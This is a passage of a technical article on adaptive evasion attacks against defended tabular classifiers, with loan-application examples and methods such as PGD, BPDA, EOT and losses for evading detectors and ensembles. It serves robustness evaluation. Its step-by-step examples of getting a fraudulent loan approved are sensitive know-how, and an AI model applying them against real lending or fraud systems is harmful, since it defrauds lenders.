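# Adaptive attacks on defended tabular classifiers, and how far their results carry across model families

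## Tabular classifiers, evasion attacks and what makes an attack adaptive

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a class to a row of named features, such as a loan application, a network connection or a patient's record. Banks use these models to score credit and screen transactions, and security teams use them to detect phishing sites and intrusions. An evasion attack changes a row at prediction time so that the trained model misclassifies it. It doesn't alter the model or its training data, unlike a poisoning attack, which corrupts the data before training.

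Research on evasion developed around images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly and still have a valid image. An attacker has less freedom with a row of a table, because each column has a meaning and many combinations of values cannot occur. The tabular literature is also small. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found 53 papers that propose new attacks on tabular models, the earliest from 2018.

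As an invented example, a loan application has five features. The applicant reports an income of 42,000 a year and wants to borrow 10,000 over 36 months. At the lender's interest rate of 1% a month, the monthly instalment is 332.14. The credit bureau's file shows one past default. The lender's model correctly rejects the application. The attacker, who may well be the applicant, wants it approved.

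### Three families of model

The lender's model could be a tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, which runs the row through many decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of threshold tests (income below 40,000? term of 60 months?) that ends in a leaf, which holds a number. A random forest averages the numbers from all its trees, while XGBoost adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. The output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps.

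A neural network trained on the lender's own data puts the five features on a common scale and passes them through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives a probability for each decision. In this model, a small change in income usually produces a small change in the probability, and calculus gives its direction and rate.

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are transformers that their developers pretrained on large numbers of mostly synthetic tables. *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) describes how a generator draws a random causal model and samples a dataset from it. Pretraining then penalises the transformer for assigning low probability to the true labels of held-out rows. The lender can use the pretrained model without further training, by supplying past applications with known outcomes as context and adding the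 new application as a row to predict. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) writes this prediction as h(x | X_context, Y_context, θ). The prediction for x depends on the labelled rows in the context as well as the weights θ, so the same application could pass with one context and fail with another.

None of the three has replaced the others. According to Peroni and colleagues, foundation models now beat boosted trees on many benchmarks but still trail them on some.

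### The attack as a constrained search

Write x for the original row, y for its correct class, h for the classifier and Ω for the set of rules that any possible row must satisfy. In the formulation of Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  x + δ satisfies Ω,  and  h(x + δ) ≠ y.

If the search succeeds, x + δ is an adversarial example. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and interpreting it requires knowing the norm and the feature scaling. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the change in each feature. Under the L2 norm, it caps the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, so a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the others. Simonetto and colleagues use L2 with ε = 0.5. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses L∞ with ε = 0.1 on standardised features, where one unit is one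 standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000, the *FraudBench* budget lets the applicant overstate income by up to 3,000.

The rules in Ω, the feature constraints, come in four kinds.

| Constraint | In the loan row | A change it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The past default sits in the credit bureau's file | Setting past defaults to 0 |
| Range | The lender offers loans from 1,000 to 40,000 | Asking for 500 |
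| Type | The term is either 36 or 60 months | A term of 41.7 months |
| Relation | The instalment follows from amount, rate and term | A loan of 9,500 with the instalment still at 332.14 |

The relation in the last row is a real one. Zeng and colleagues enforce it on data from the lending platform Lending Club:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 9,500 would need an instalment of 315.54. Whether a feature counts as fixed depends on who is attacking as well as on what nature allows. Zeng and colleagues let a borrower influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, and put credit-bureau records out of reach.

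Evaluations differ in how much of Ω they check. AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, marks a row invalid under three conditions. All three concern how categories are coded (for example, a term coded as both 36 and 60 months), so they would not detect a wrong instalment.

A small δ can still change the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching employment status from "employed" to "unemployed", which changes only one feature but would rightly change a lender's decision. They also report the opposing view of Kireev and colleagues, who hold that the threat is real whenever a feasible row gets the attacker what he wants, even if its true label has changed. This view seems more useful for fraud, though it gives "misclassified" a looser meaning than it has for images.

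### Projected gradient descent

For a model with usable gradients, the standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update, which for the L∞ norm reads

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) ).

Here xₜ is the row after t steps, and x₀ is the original row or a random point within the budget. L(xₜ, y) is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y, so it rises as that probability falls. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓ L is the rate at which the loss changes as one feature increases, with the model's weights fixed. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, and the step size α sets how far each feature moves. Proj returns the result to the permitted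 region, which for L∞ means clipping every feature to within ε of its original value. Under L2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and Proj shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.04, and the gradient is positive for income and negative for the loan amount at every step. Three steps would raise income by 0.12 standard deviations, and the projection cuts this back to 0.1. The row now has an income of 45,000 and a slightly smaller loan. If the model approves it, the attack has nominally succeeded.

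Basic projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeds only on paper, because it respects the perturbation budget but ignores the feasibility constraints Ω. On a loan application, it will reduce the number of past defaults, set the term to a fractional value and change the instalment without regard to the loan amount. Versions of PGD for tabular data penalise such violations and repair them. Tree ensembles pose a separate difficulty because their output is piecewise constant, which leaves PGD no useful gradient to follow.

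### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is measured as the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Its true value is the share of rows that no permitted δ can make the model misclassify. A successful attack proves that a row is vulnerable, but a failed attack is inconclusive, because another search, or the same one with more steps, might have succeeded. Every failed attack still counts as a correct classification, so the measured figure is either equal to the true value or too high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a proof that no permitted δ causes a misclassification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

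A model can appear perfectly robust under one attack and lose nearly all its accuracy under another. On a credit-scoring dataset, Simonetto and colleagues attacked RLN, a type of neural network, which had a clean accuracy of 68.3% on the evaluated rows. An older constrained version of PGD left accuracy at 68.3%, while their own attack, CAPGD, reduced it to 0.2% with the same budget. The choice of attack also matters for tree models. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) averaged the accuracy of an XGBoost phishing detector over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 0.98 against ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to the input, and 0.36 against Square Attack, a random search.

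In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues attacked a small network on the Lending Club data under one fixed budget and counted the rows that changed the prediction and satisfied every constraint. Running the attack without constraints and then discarding the invalid rows left 3.7 successes, averaged over three runs. Repairing the instalment after each step raised the count to 2,071.0, and also freezing every feature that a borrower cannot alter raised it to 2,832.3. Freezing features cannot create new adversarial examples, since each one was already available to the less restricted attacker, so the count could not have risen if the search had been ideal. It rose because the less restricted search had ended at invalid rows and missed valid adversarial examples.

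An evaluation should therefore combine attacks row by row. If one attack flips 40 of 100 correctly rejected applications and another flips 30, with 10 in common, averaging the two attacks gives a robust accuracy of 65%, and the stronger attack alone gives 60%. Counting a row as lost when either attack flips it gives 40%, the tightest of the three upper bounds. Such partial overlap is fairly common. In the experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows where the other attacks failed, and a genetic search called MOEVA did so on another 953.

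Robust accuracy also depends on which rows are counted and how. Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows of the critical class (rejected loans, in the credit data), leave already misclassified rows unchanged, and count an invalid output as a correct classification. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack's success rate only when every attacked row was classified correctly before the attack.

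### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. Athalye and colleagues also include the defence, except for the random draws that a randomised defence makes at test time, although the attacker knows their distribution. For foundation models, Djilani and colleagues add the labelled context rows, which are needed to compute the prediction and its gradient. With score-only access, the attacker submits rows and receives probabilities, as from a lending portal that displays a risk score. With label-only access, the attacker receives only the decision, such as "approved" or "declined". In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target, which requires almost no queries to the target beforehand.

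Of the 61 attacks in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 32 are black-box, meaning that they work without the model's internals, 23 are white-box, and 6 assume partial knowledge. These labels describe the information the search uses, which can differ from what the attack's designer knows. Tramèr and colleagues had full access to every defence they studied, but found that methods using only the model's scores or only its labels sometimes did better where the loss was hard to differentiate.

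### The main kinds of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Robust tree training chooses splits, or refits the ensemble on attacked rows, so that small changes in a feature push fewer rows across a threshold that changes the prediction. Input preprocessing alters the row before it reaches the model. For example, Zeng and colleagues clip numerical values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Detection adds a separate check that rejects suspicious rows. Randomisation randomly transforms the input or the model at each prediction, so the attacker has no fixed system to target. Mixed ensembles average the outputs of different types of model; the one in *FraudBench* combines logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

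*RAD-TFM* uses "adversarial training" to mean training the model against a generator that looks for kinds of synthetic dataset on which the model predicts poorly. The aim is better accuracy on ordinary data, and the experiments don't test manipulated rows.

Most of the evidence still comes from attacks on undefended models. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, only 19 tested an attack against any defence, and 15 of those tested just one defence.

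### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In security research, an adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is in place and with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues studied how nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 worked, and found that seven seemed strong because an attacker could not use their gradients. Attacks built around that weakness broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper reported an adaptive attack, which Tramèr and colleagues define as one "specifically designed to target a given defense". They still broke all thirteen defences they examined, and concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

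In optimisation, "adaptive" describes a step size. PGD's fixed step size, α, is a weakness because the result depends heavily on its value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced it with a rule that halves the step when the loss stops rising often enough. Simonetto and colleagues applied this rule to tabular data, and the "Adaptive" in Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) refers to it. They call the method "a new adaptive attack", which is accurate in the optimisation sense, but the rule responds only to the loss along the attack's path and works the same way whether or not the model has a defence.

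Other paper titles add to the confusion. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents a method that needs no tuning for each new defence and counts this as an advantage, which is nearly the opposite of what Tramèr and colleagues ask for. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) separates the two ideas. It treats the self-adjusting step as a component that any iterative attack can use, and separately searches for a combination of losses, attack sequences and ways of processing the network that breaks a particular defence. Because the search starts from a finished defence, the resulting attack is adaptive in the security sense. Tramèr and colleagues had maintained that such attacks cannot be automated. Which view is right depends on whether the components available to the search cover the weakness of the next defence.

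The confusion can lead an honest team to make a false claim. Suppose a team protects its loan network by rounding every numerical feature before it enters the network. The team runs CAPGD through the whole system with the published settings. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient of the classification loss comes out as zero. The loss does not rise, so the rule halves the step size, but with a zero gradient the row stays unchanged at any step size. Robust accuracy ends up near clean accuracy, and the paper reports that the defence "withstands an adaptive attack", although the team never adapted the attack to the rounding. An attacker who knew about the rounding could compute gradients as if it were absent and then test the resulting rows on the full system.

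This case is hypothetical, but similar ones are documented. Tramèr and colleagues report that papers commonly take an "adaptive" attack that broke an earlier defence and apply it to a new one without considering what should change.

A self-adjusting attack can still be a useful test. Croce and Hein ran their fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on more than 50 published models and lowered the reported robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. They offer it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Whether an attack is adapted to the defence also matters less for some defences than for others. Simonetto and colleagues ran their attacks with fixed settings on adversarially trained networks, which had no extra component between the input row and the network, so the gradient already passed through the entire defence. Results from fixed settings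 are much harder to trust when a defence adds preprocessing, detection or randomisation.

Whether an evaluation is adaptive therefore depends on how the evaluators use an attack, not on which attack they choose. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a defence paper on images, makes even AutoAttack adaptive by directing it at the entire defence mechanism rather than at the classifier alone. Readers can check any tabular result the same way, by asking whether a different defence would have led to a different attack.

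## Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack takes its shape from the finished defence. Tramèr and colleagues describe how they arrived at each of theirs, failed attempts included, and their method comes down to five steps:

1. Write the whole defended pipeline as one function, from the submitted row to the final decision.
2. Find the component that stops a plain attack such as PGD.
3. Choose a loss that is highest only where the attack has really succeeded.
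4. Maximise that loss within the perturbation budget and the feature constraints.
5. Check that the search has converged, and return to step 2 if it hasn't.

Suppose the lender rounds each income (the function g), passes the result to a network (f), and refers the application to a clerk whenever an anomaly score d(x) exceeds a threshold τ. As one function, the pipeline is

F(x) = "refer" if d(x) > τ, and f(g(x)) otherwise.

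The applicant needs F(x + δ) to be "approve", so a row that fools f but triggers the detector has failed.

Leaving a component out of this function can make a weak defence look strong. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied compresses each image before classifying it. Its designers built adversarial examples against the classifier alone, ran them through the compression, and reported over 75% accuracy against an attacker allowed to change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the function they attacked, which took no special technique because every operation was already differentiable. Their successful attacks changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a model with no defence.

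An attacker can find the component that blocks PGD by removing components one at a time and rerunning the search. For example, if PGD flips many rows once rounding is removed, rounding was the obstacle, but those rows must still be tested on the full pipeline before they count as successes. Reading the code also helps, because it can differ from the published description. In one defence, the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, so its steps became tiny whenever the model was confident. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% of the time with a loss whose gradient varies less in size.

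### Rounding and binning

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a pipeline by multiplying the derivatives of its parts. For a preprocessor g followed by a classifier f,

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x),

where J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g. For rounding, J_g(x) is zero almost everywhere, which is why the gradient vanished in the earlier CAPGD example. Athalye and colleagues introduced a remedy called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the true g on the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and substitutes the derivative of a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. For a preprocessor that changes its input only slightly, the identity function will often do as the stand-in. J_g then becomes the identity matrix, and the attacker uses the classifier's own gradient at the rounded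 row.

A logistic model small enough to work by hand shows the effect. Suppose that the applicant can change only income, and let r be the income in thousands after rounding to the nearest 1,000. The model gives

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 0.2 · (r − 44.3),

where the constant 44.3 absorbs the other features. It approves when P exceeds one half. The correct decision is to reject, so the loss is −log(1 − P), and its derivative with respect to r is 0.2 · P. The applicant earns 42,000, the budget allows a change of 3,000, and each step of PGD moves income by 1,200.

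At 42,000 the model gives P = 0.387, so the loss rises by about 0.077 per thousand of rounded income. The plain gradient multiplies this by the slope of the rounding function, which is zero. PGD therefore takes a step of length zero and stays at 42,000 however long it runs. With the identity as stand-in, the slope is 1, the gradient is positive, and the search moves:

| Step | Income | Rounded income | P(approve) | Plain gradient | Stand-in gradient | Decision |
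|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 0.387 | 0 | 0.077 | Reject |
| 1 | 43,200 | 43,000 | 0.435 | 0 | 0.087 | Reject |
| 2 | 44,400 | 44,000 | 0.485 | 0 | 0.097 | Reject |
| 3 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0.535 | 0 | 0.107 | Approve |

The last step would have reached 45,600, but the projection brings it back to 45,000. The forward pass has to keep the true rounding. Without it, an attacker at step 2 would compute z = 0.2 · (44.4 − 44.3) = 0.02, take this for an approval and stop, but the real pipeline would round 44,400 down and reject the application. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was either useless or many times less effective than using it only on the backward pass.

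Binning needs a slightly different stand-in. A lender might divide income by 100,000 and code it as ten indicators, where indicator k is 1 if the scaled income x exceeds k/10. An income of 42,000 becomes 1111000000. For images, this code is called thermometer encoding, and its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced each indicator on the backward pass with min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which rises steadily where the indicator jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same budget.

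Binning can also give some rows real protection. With bands 10,000 wide and a budget of 3,000, an applicant on 45,000 can't leave the band, so no change to income alone within that budget will alter the decision. An applicant on 48,000 can cross into the next band, but the plain gradient is zero for both. With a single binned feature, the evaluator can determine whether a row is protected by trying every band within reach.

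BPDA works only as well as the stand-in imitates the component. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on arbitrary functions and say the component should already be almost differentiable. If a preprocessor changes the row a lot, the attacker may need to train an imitation of it or use a change of variables. Suppose the lender's preprocessor recomputes every instalment from the amount, rate and term. An attacker can search over the amount and term alone and calculate the instalment from the formula, so the preprocessor leaves the row as it is. Athalye and colleagues also use a change of variables against image defences that push each input towards a learned set of natural images.

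### Added noise

Suppose the lender instead adds random noise to income before each prediction. The gradient now changes from one prediction to the next, and a step that raises the loss under one draw of the noise may lower it under another. The usual answer is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over n independent draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y),

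where f_r is the pipeline with random draw r. Suppose that the gradient for income follows a roughly normal distribution across draws, with a standard deviation four times its mean. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 40% of the time, and an average of 40 draws about 6% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. BPDA alone left accuracy at 35%, and adding EOT with 40 draws reduced it to 15%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads images, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, counting a success only when the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

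The averaging has to happen at every step of the search. A third defence mixes each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers ran several separate attacks, averaged the finished perturbations, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged within the gradient computation at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% measured for the same model without mixing.

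Randomness also means an attacker can resubmit the same input and get a different result. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that misclassified unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same image repeatedly was enough to attack it. If noise alone made a lending portal wrongly approve an application 5% of the time, an applicant who submitted the same form 14 times would have about a 51% chance of at least one approval.

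### A classifier with a detector

When a detector guards the classifier, the attacker has two conditions to meet. Let m(x) be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "reject". The application goes through when m(x) > 0 and d(x) ≤ τ. An obvious loss adds the two goals together:

m(x) − λ · (d(x) − τ).

Suppose λ = 1. A row with m = 5 that overshoots the detector's threshold by 2 scores 3, and the lender refers it to a clerk. A row with m = 0.5 that stays 0.5 below the threshold scores only 1, yet it gets the loan. Even a perfect optimiser would choose the wrong row, which is the defect that Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss. One consistent alternative is

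J(x) = min( m(x), τ − d(x) ),

which is positive only if the model approves the row and the detector lets it pass. It scores the two rows above at −2 and 0.5.

Tramèr and colleagues handled the two conditions in stages when they attacked an image defence that has a separate detector for each class. The defence accepts an image if the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The designers' own attack had used a loss that raised the scores of detectors that played no part in the decision, which wasted much of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, changed the image until the classifier predicted that class by a small margin, and then raised only the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

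Some detectors look for the traces of familiar attacks. PGD tends to produce rows on which the model is unusually confident, and attacks that seek the smallest possible change end up unusually close to the decision boundary. A detector can learn both patterns, but an attacker can avoid both by imitating an ordinary input. For a chosen clean input x* of another class, Tramèr and colleagues minimised

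‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²,

where z is the vector of class scores. Against a detector that watches how these scores react to noise, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%, this loss combined with EOT fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the examples. The designers had also tried EOT, but with the ordinary PGD loss, and it had achieved little. On the loan data, x* would be an application that deserved approval. Matching its scores would deceive a detector that reads only the scores. A detector that examines the features themselves has to appear in the loss.

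### Several models voting

For an ensemble that averages M models, the attacker should apply the loss to the average:

L(x, y) = −log( (1/M) · Σₘ pₘ(y | x) ),

where pₘ(y | x) is the probability that model m gives to the correct class. Fooling one member is often not enough, and fooling all of them may be unnecessary. Take an ensemble of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. If the XGBoost member stays at an approval probability of 0.2, the ensemble still approves once the other two average more than 0.65. An attacker may therefore get past it without any useful gradient from the trees.

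A majority vote needs a different loss. Approval probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 average 0.62, but two of the three models reject. The median is a consistent objective, because the majority approves only when the median exceeds one half. A consistent loss isn't always essential, however. Tramèr and colleagues knew that the plain average was inconsistent for three networks that decide by majority vote, but attacking it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

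Combining models can also make the gradient inaccurate by accident. One ensemble of image classifiers applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials that cancel mathematically but lose precision in floating-point arithmetic. Its designers reported 57% accuracy under attack. Removing the redundant operations and changing the attack's loss reduced this to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, restarting five times and counting a success at any step reduced it further, to below 5%.

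### Why adversarial training needs no special trick

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds nothing at prediction time, so the pipeline is just the network (F = f). A strong white-box attack run to convergence is therefore the right test from the start. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of the standard method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

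Adversarial training can still mask gradients in some configurations. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found masking in TRADES, a popular variant, under certain choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting. The evaluator therefore has to check that the attack has converged on adversarially trained models too.

A model trained with a weak attack may learn to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under the attack used in its training. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. A defence that adds a component therefore needs to be trained, as well as tested, against an attack adapted to that component.

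### Signs that the search has failed

If an attack stops searching too early, accuracy stays high, just as it would for a robust model. Tramèr and colleagues tested an ensemble defence with a reported accuracy of 48%, at first changing only the settings of the designers' own attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%, after which further steps made no difference. Three restarts then lowered it to 7%, and an attack that approaches the decision boundary from the other side eventually lowered it to 0%. So accuracy must stop falling as steps are added for a search to have converged, but a different kind of search may still find more adversarial examples. Tabular networks can be just as sensitive to the step size, as the experiments on constrained PGD below show.

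Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients, each a result that could not occur if the attacks searched perfectly. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step, because it can take that step and continue. A white-box attack should do at least as well as one with less information. But for thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.

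Random noise should not find adversarial examples when a gradient attack finds none. In the rounding example, plain PGD from the original row never succeeds, but any income from 44,500 to 45,000 gains approval. That interval is one twelfth of the permitted range, so 50 uniform random draws would have about a 99% chance of flipping the decision at least once. The same random-noise control appears later in a tabular experiment on tree ensembles.

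A larger ε should also help the attack, since it permits every change that a smaller one does and more. The image ensemble with the redundant logarithms kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn any image into a uniform grey square. Tramèr and colleagues saw that accuracy should have fallen to zero, although the ensemble's designers had cited its decline as evidence against gradient masking.

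The usual rule for images, that an attack with an unlimited budget must always succeed, does not always hold for tables. If a lender rejects everyone with a past default, no change to income or loan amount will get such an applicant approved, so a success rate below 100% is correct. A fairer check removes the budget, keeps the feature constraints, and copies the changeable features of an approved application into the rejected row. If the new row is valid and gets approved, an attack without a budget should also have found a way to change the decision.

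### One verdict per row

When several attacks have run, counting row by row, as in the previous section, gives the bound

robust accuracy ≤ (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ 1[ F(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ],

where a ranges over the attacks and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction stays correct. Athalye and colleagues recommend this order, with the minimum inside the average, because a real attacker can try every method on a row and keep whichever works.

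Averaging over attacks measures how the model would fare against an attacker who picks a method at random, which is not what anyone wants to know. Adding weak attacks also makes the model look more robust. In the earlier example with two attacks, adding a third that never succeeds would raise the mean from 65% to about 77% but leave the row-by-row figure at 40%. Close relatives of PGD also add little to the test, because they tend to fail on the same rows as PGD.

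If a randomised defence has a 5% chance of error on each prediction from noise alone, 20 attempts will produce at least one error on about 64% of rows, even if the attack does nothing. The evaluator should therefore choose the best candidate for each row and test it again on fresh random draws.

### The thirteen defences of 2020

Most of these lessons come from defences whose designers had already tried to break them. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen from recent machine-learning conferences to represent different ideas. Twelve protected image classifiers, and one detected manipulated audio in speech recognition. The researchers contacted every team before publication. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

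The attacks varied in how much accuracy they removed. One defence combined adversarial training with activation functions that jump at the slightest change, a design intended to destroy the gradient. Its accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% under an attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input. The adversarially trained version of the pixel-deletion defence kept 32% accuracy, but adversarial training alone would have given over 40%. In most cases the defended model was no more robust than an ordinary baseline.

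Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, and attributed the failure of earlier attacks to the way the defences' designers had carried them out. The designers had used complicated losses with several competing terms or stopped after a few dozen steps. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, partly because for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Four of the paper's thirteen defences had also been tested with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of them, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely, and it couldn't run directly on defences that reject suspicious inputs.

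This argument is convincing for a tool fixed in advance. It is weaker for a program that reads each defence and writes a new attack, because the program would work as Tramèr and colleagues did.

### Automation since 2025

Such programs have now been tested on images. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can produce adversarial examples when given the code of published defences. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of a set of simplified, homework-style defences and 37% of those in real research code. The best single model reported on the research code, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%. Agents can therefore automate attacks on a good share of defences, and these rates are a floor for current agents, which run on much stronger models. The results don't show how many of the unbroken defences are robust and how many a better attack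 would break.

In their preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) show more clearly where agents fail by dividing the task into running the defence, making it differentiable, taking one gradient step and running an iterative attack. Of 51 real implementations, their best agent got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. It took a useful gradient step on 13 and broke 11, where breaking a defence means reducing its accuracy to less than half the clean value. Many failures came from ordinary software problems, such as outdated libraries. But when a defence had a gradient that didn't help the attack, the agent never found the right fix.

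Detecting masked gradients may be easier to automate than getting around them. Talluri built a testing framework with more than 50 attacks and a quick screening stage, and reports that the screening was right in 92% of the CIFAR-10 configurations it flagged for masking. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) goes further and proposes agent-designed attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

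### Adaptive tests of purification

Purification has become one of the hardest defences to attack adaptively. A purifier tries to remove an attacker's changes before classification, typically by running the input through a generative model. The recent experiments all use images, but the same questions would apply to a model that reconstructs suspicious rows of a table.

Purifiers based on diffusion models add noise to an image and remove it again over many steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why they defeat AutoAttack: the gradient vanishes or explodes over the long computation, storing that computation takes too much memory, and the result is very random. Designers often turned to BPDA because it avoids the purifier's gradient, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether this was the strongest test. Talluri recounts that Kassis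 and colleagues (2025) later computed the gradients correctly, sampled enough of the randomness, and found that the robustness of these purifiers collapsed, even when they took a majority vote over several runs.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar result with simple tools. They combined PGD and EOT with a faster diffusion model as the stand-in, since the identity function doesn't work for this kind of purifier. They then tested the resulting images on other purifiers, without access to those purifiers. The attack had an average success rate of 80.4% at ε = 4/255 against purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. All the pipelines shared one classifier, so the figure measures how well the attack transfers between purifiers.

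Results for compression defences are more mixed. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked compression models with full gradients, with BPDA using the identity, and with BPDA using a network trained to imitate the compressor. Models that produce less realistic images mostly failed, while versions tuned for realism kept more accuracy. At ε = 8/255, a standard classifier defended by one compressor had 8.6% accuracy in the compressor's less realistic setting and 21.2% in its more realistic one. They conclude that realism brings some genuine robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the gap. Their default of only 10 PGD steps leaves room for doubt, because the ensemble defence of 2020 lost a lot of accuracy between 10 steps and 250. They also report the strongest attack for each model rather than for each image, so accuracy could be lower still if each image faced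 the attack that works best on it.

A purifier's designer can also remove the randomness. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which random purifiers lost most of their robustness once the attacker knew the exact random draws, not just their distribution. Their own purifier uses noise samples that are fixed in advance and known to the attacker. Its predictions are then repeatable, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the actual pipeline without averaging over random draws.

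## PGD for neural networks under feature constraints

Plain PGD works poorly on tabular data even when the network has no defence. An image has one constraint, that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and clipping enforces it. Constraints on tabular data can be non-convex or even non-differentiable, as Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), so clipping alone won't make a row satisfy them.

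### What a gradient step does to a row

Under the L∞ norm, PGD moves every feature by the same distance α. This makes no sense for a loan application in raw units, where a step of 1 would add one unit of currency to the income and a whole default to the credit file. Standardising the features makes the steps comparable but doesn't make the results valid. Suppose the only loan terms on offer are 36 and 60 months, with a standard deviation of 11 months. A step of 0.1 turns 36 months into 37.1, which rounds back to 36. Because 60 is 2.2 standard deviations away, a search that moves in small steps and rounds after each one never reaches it.

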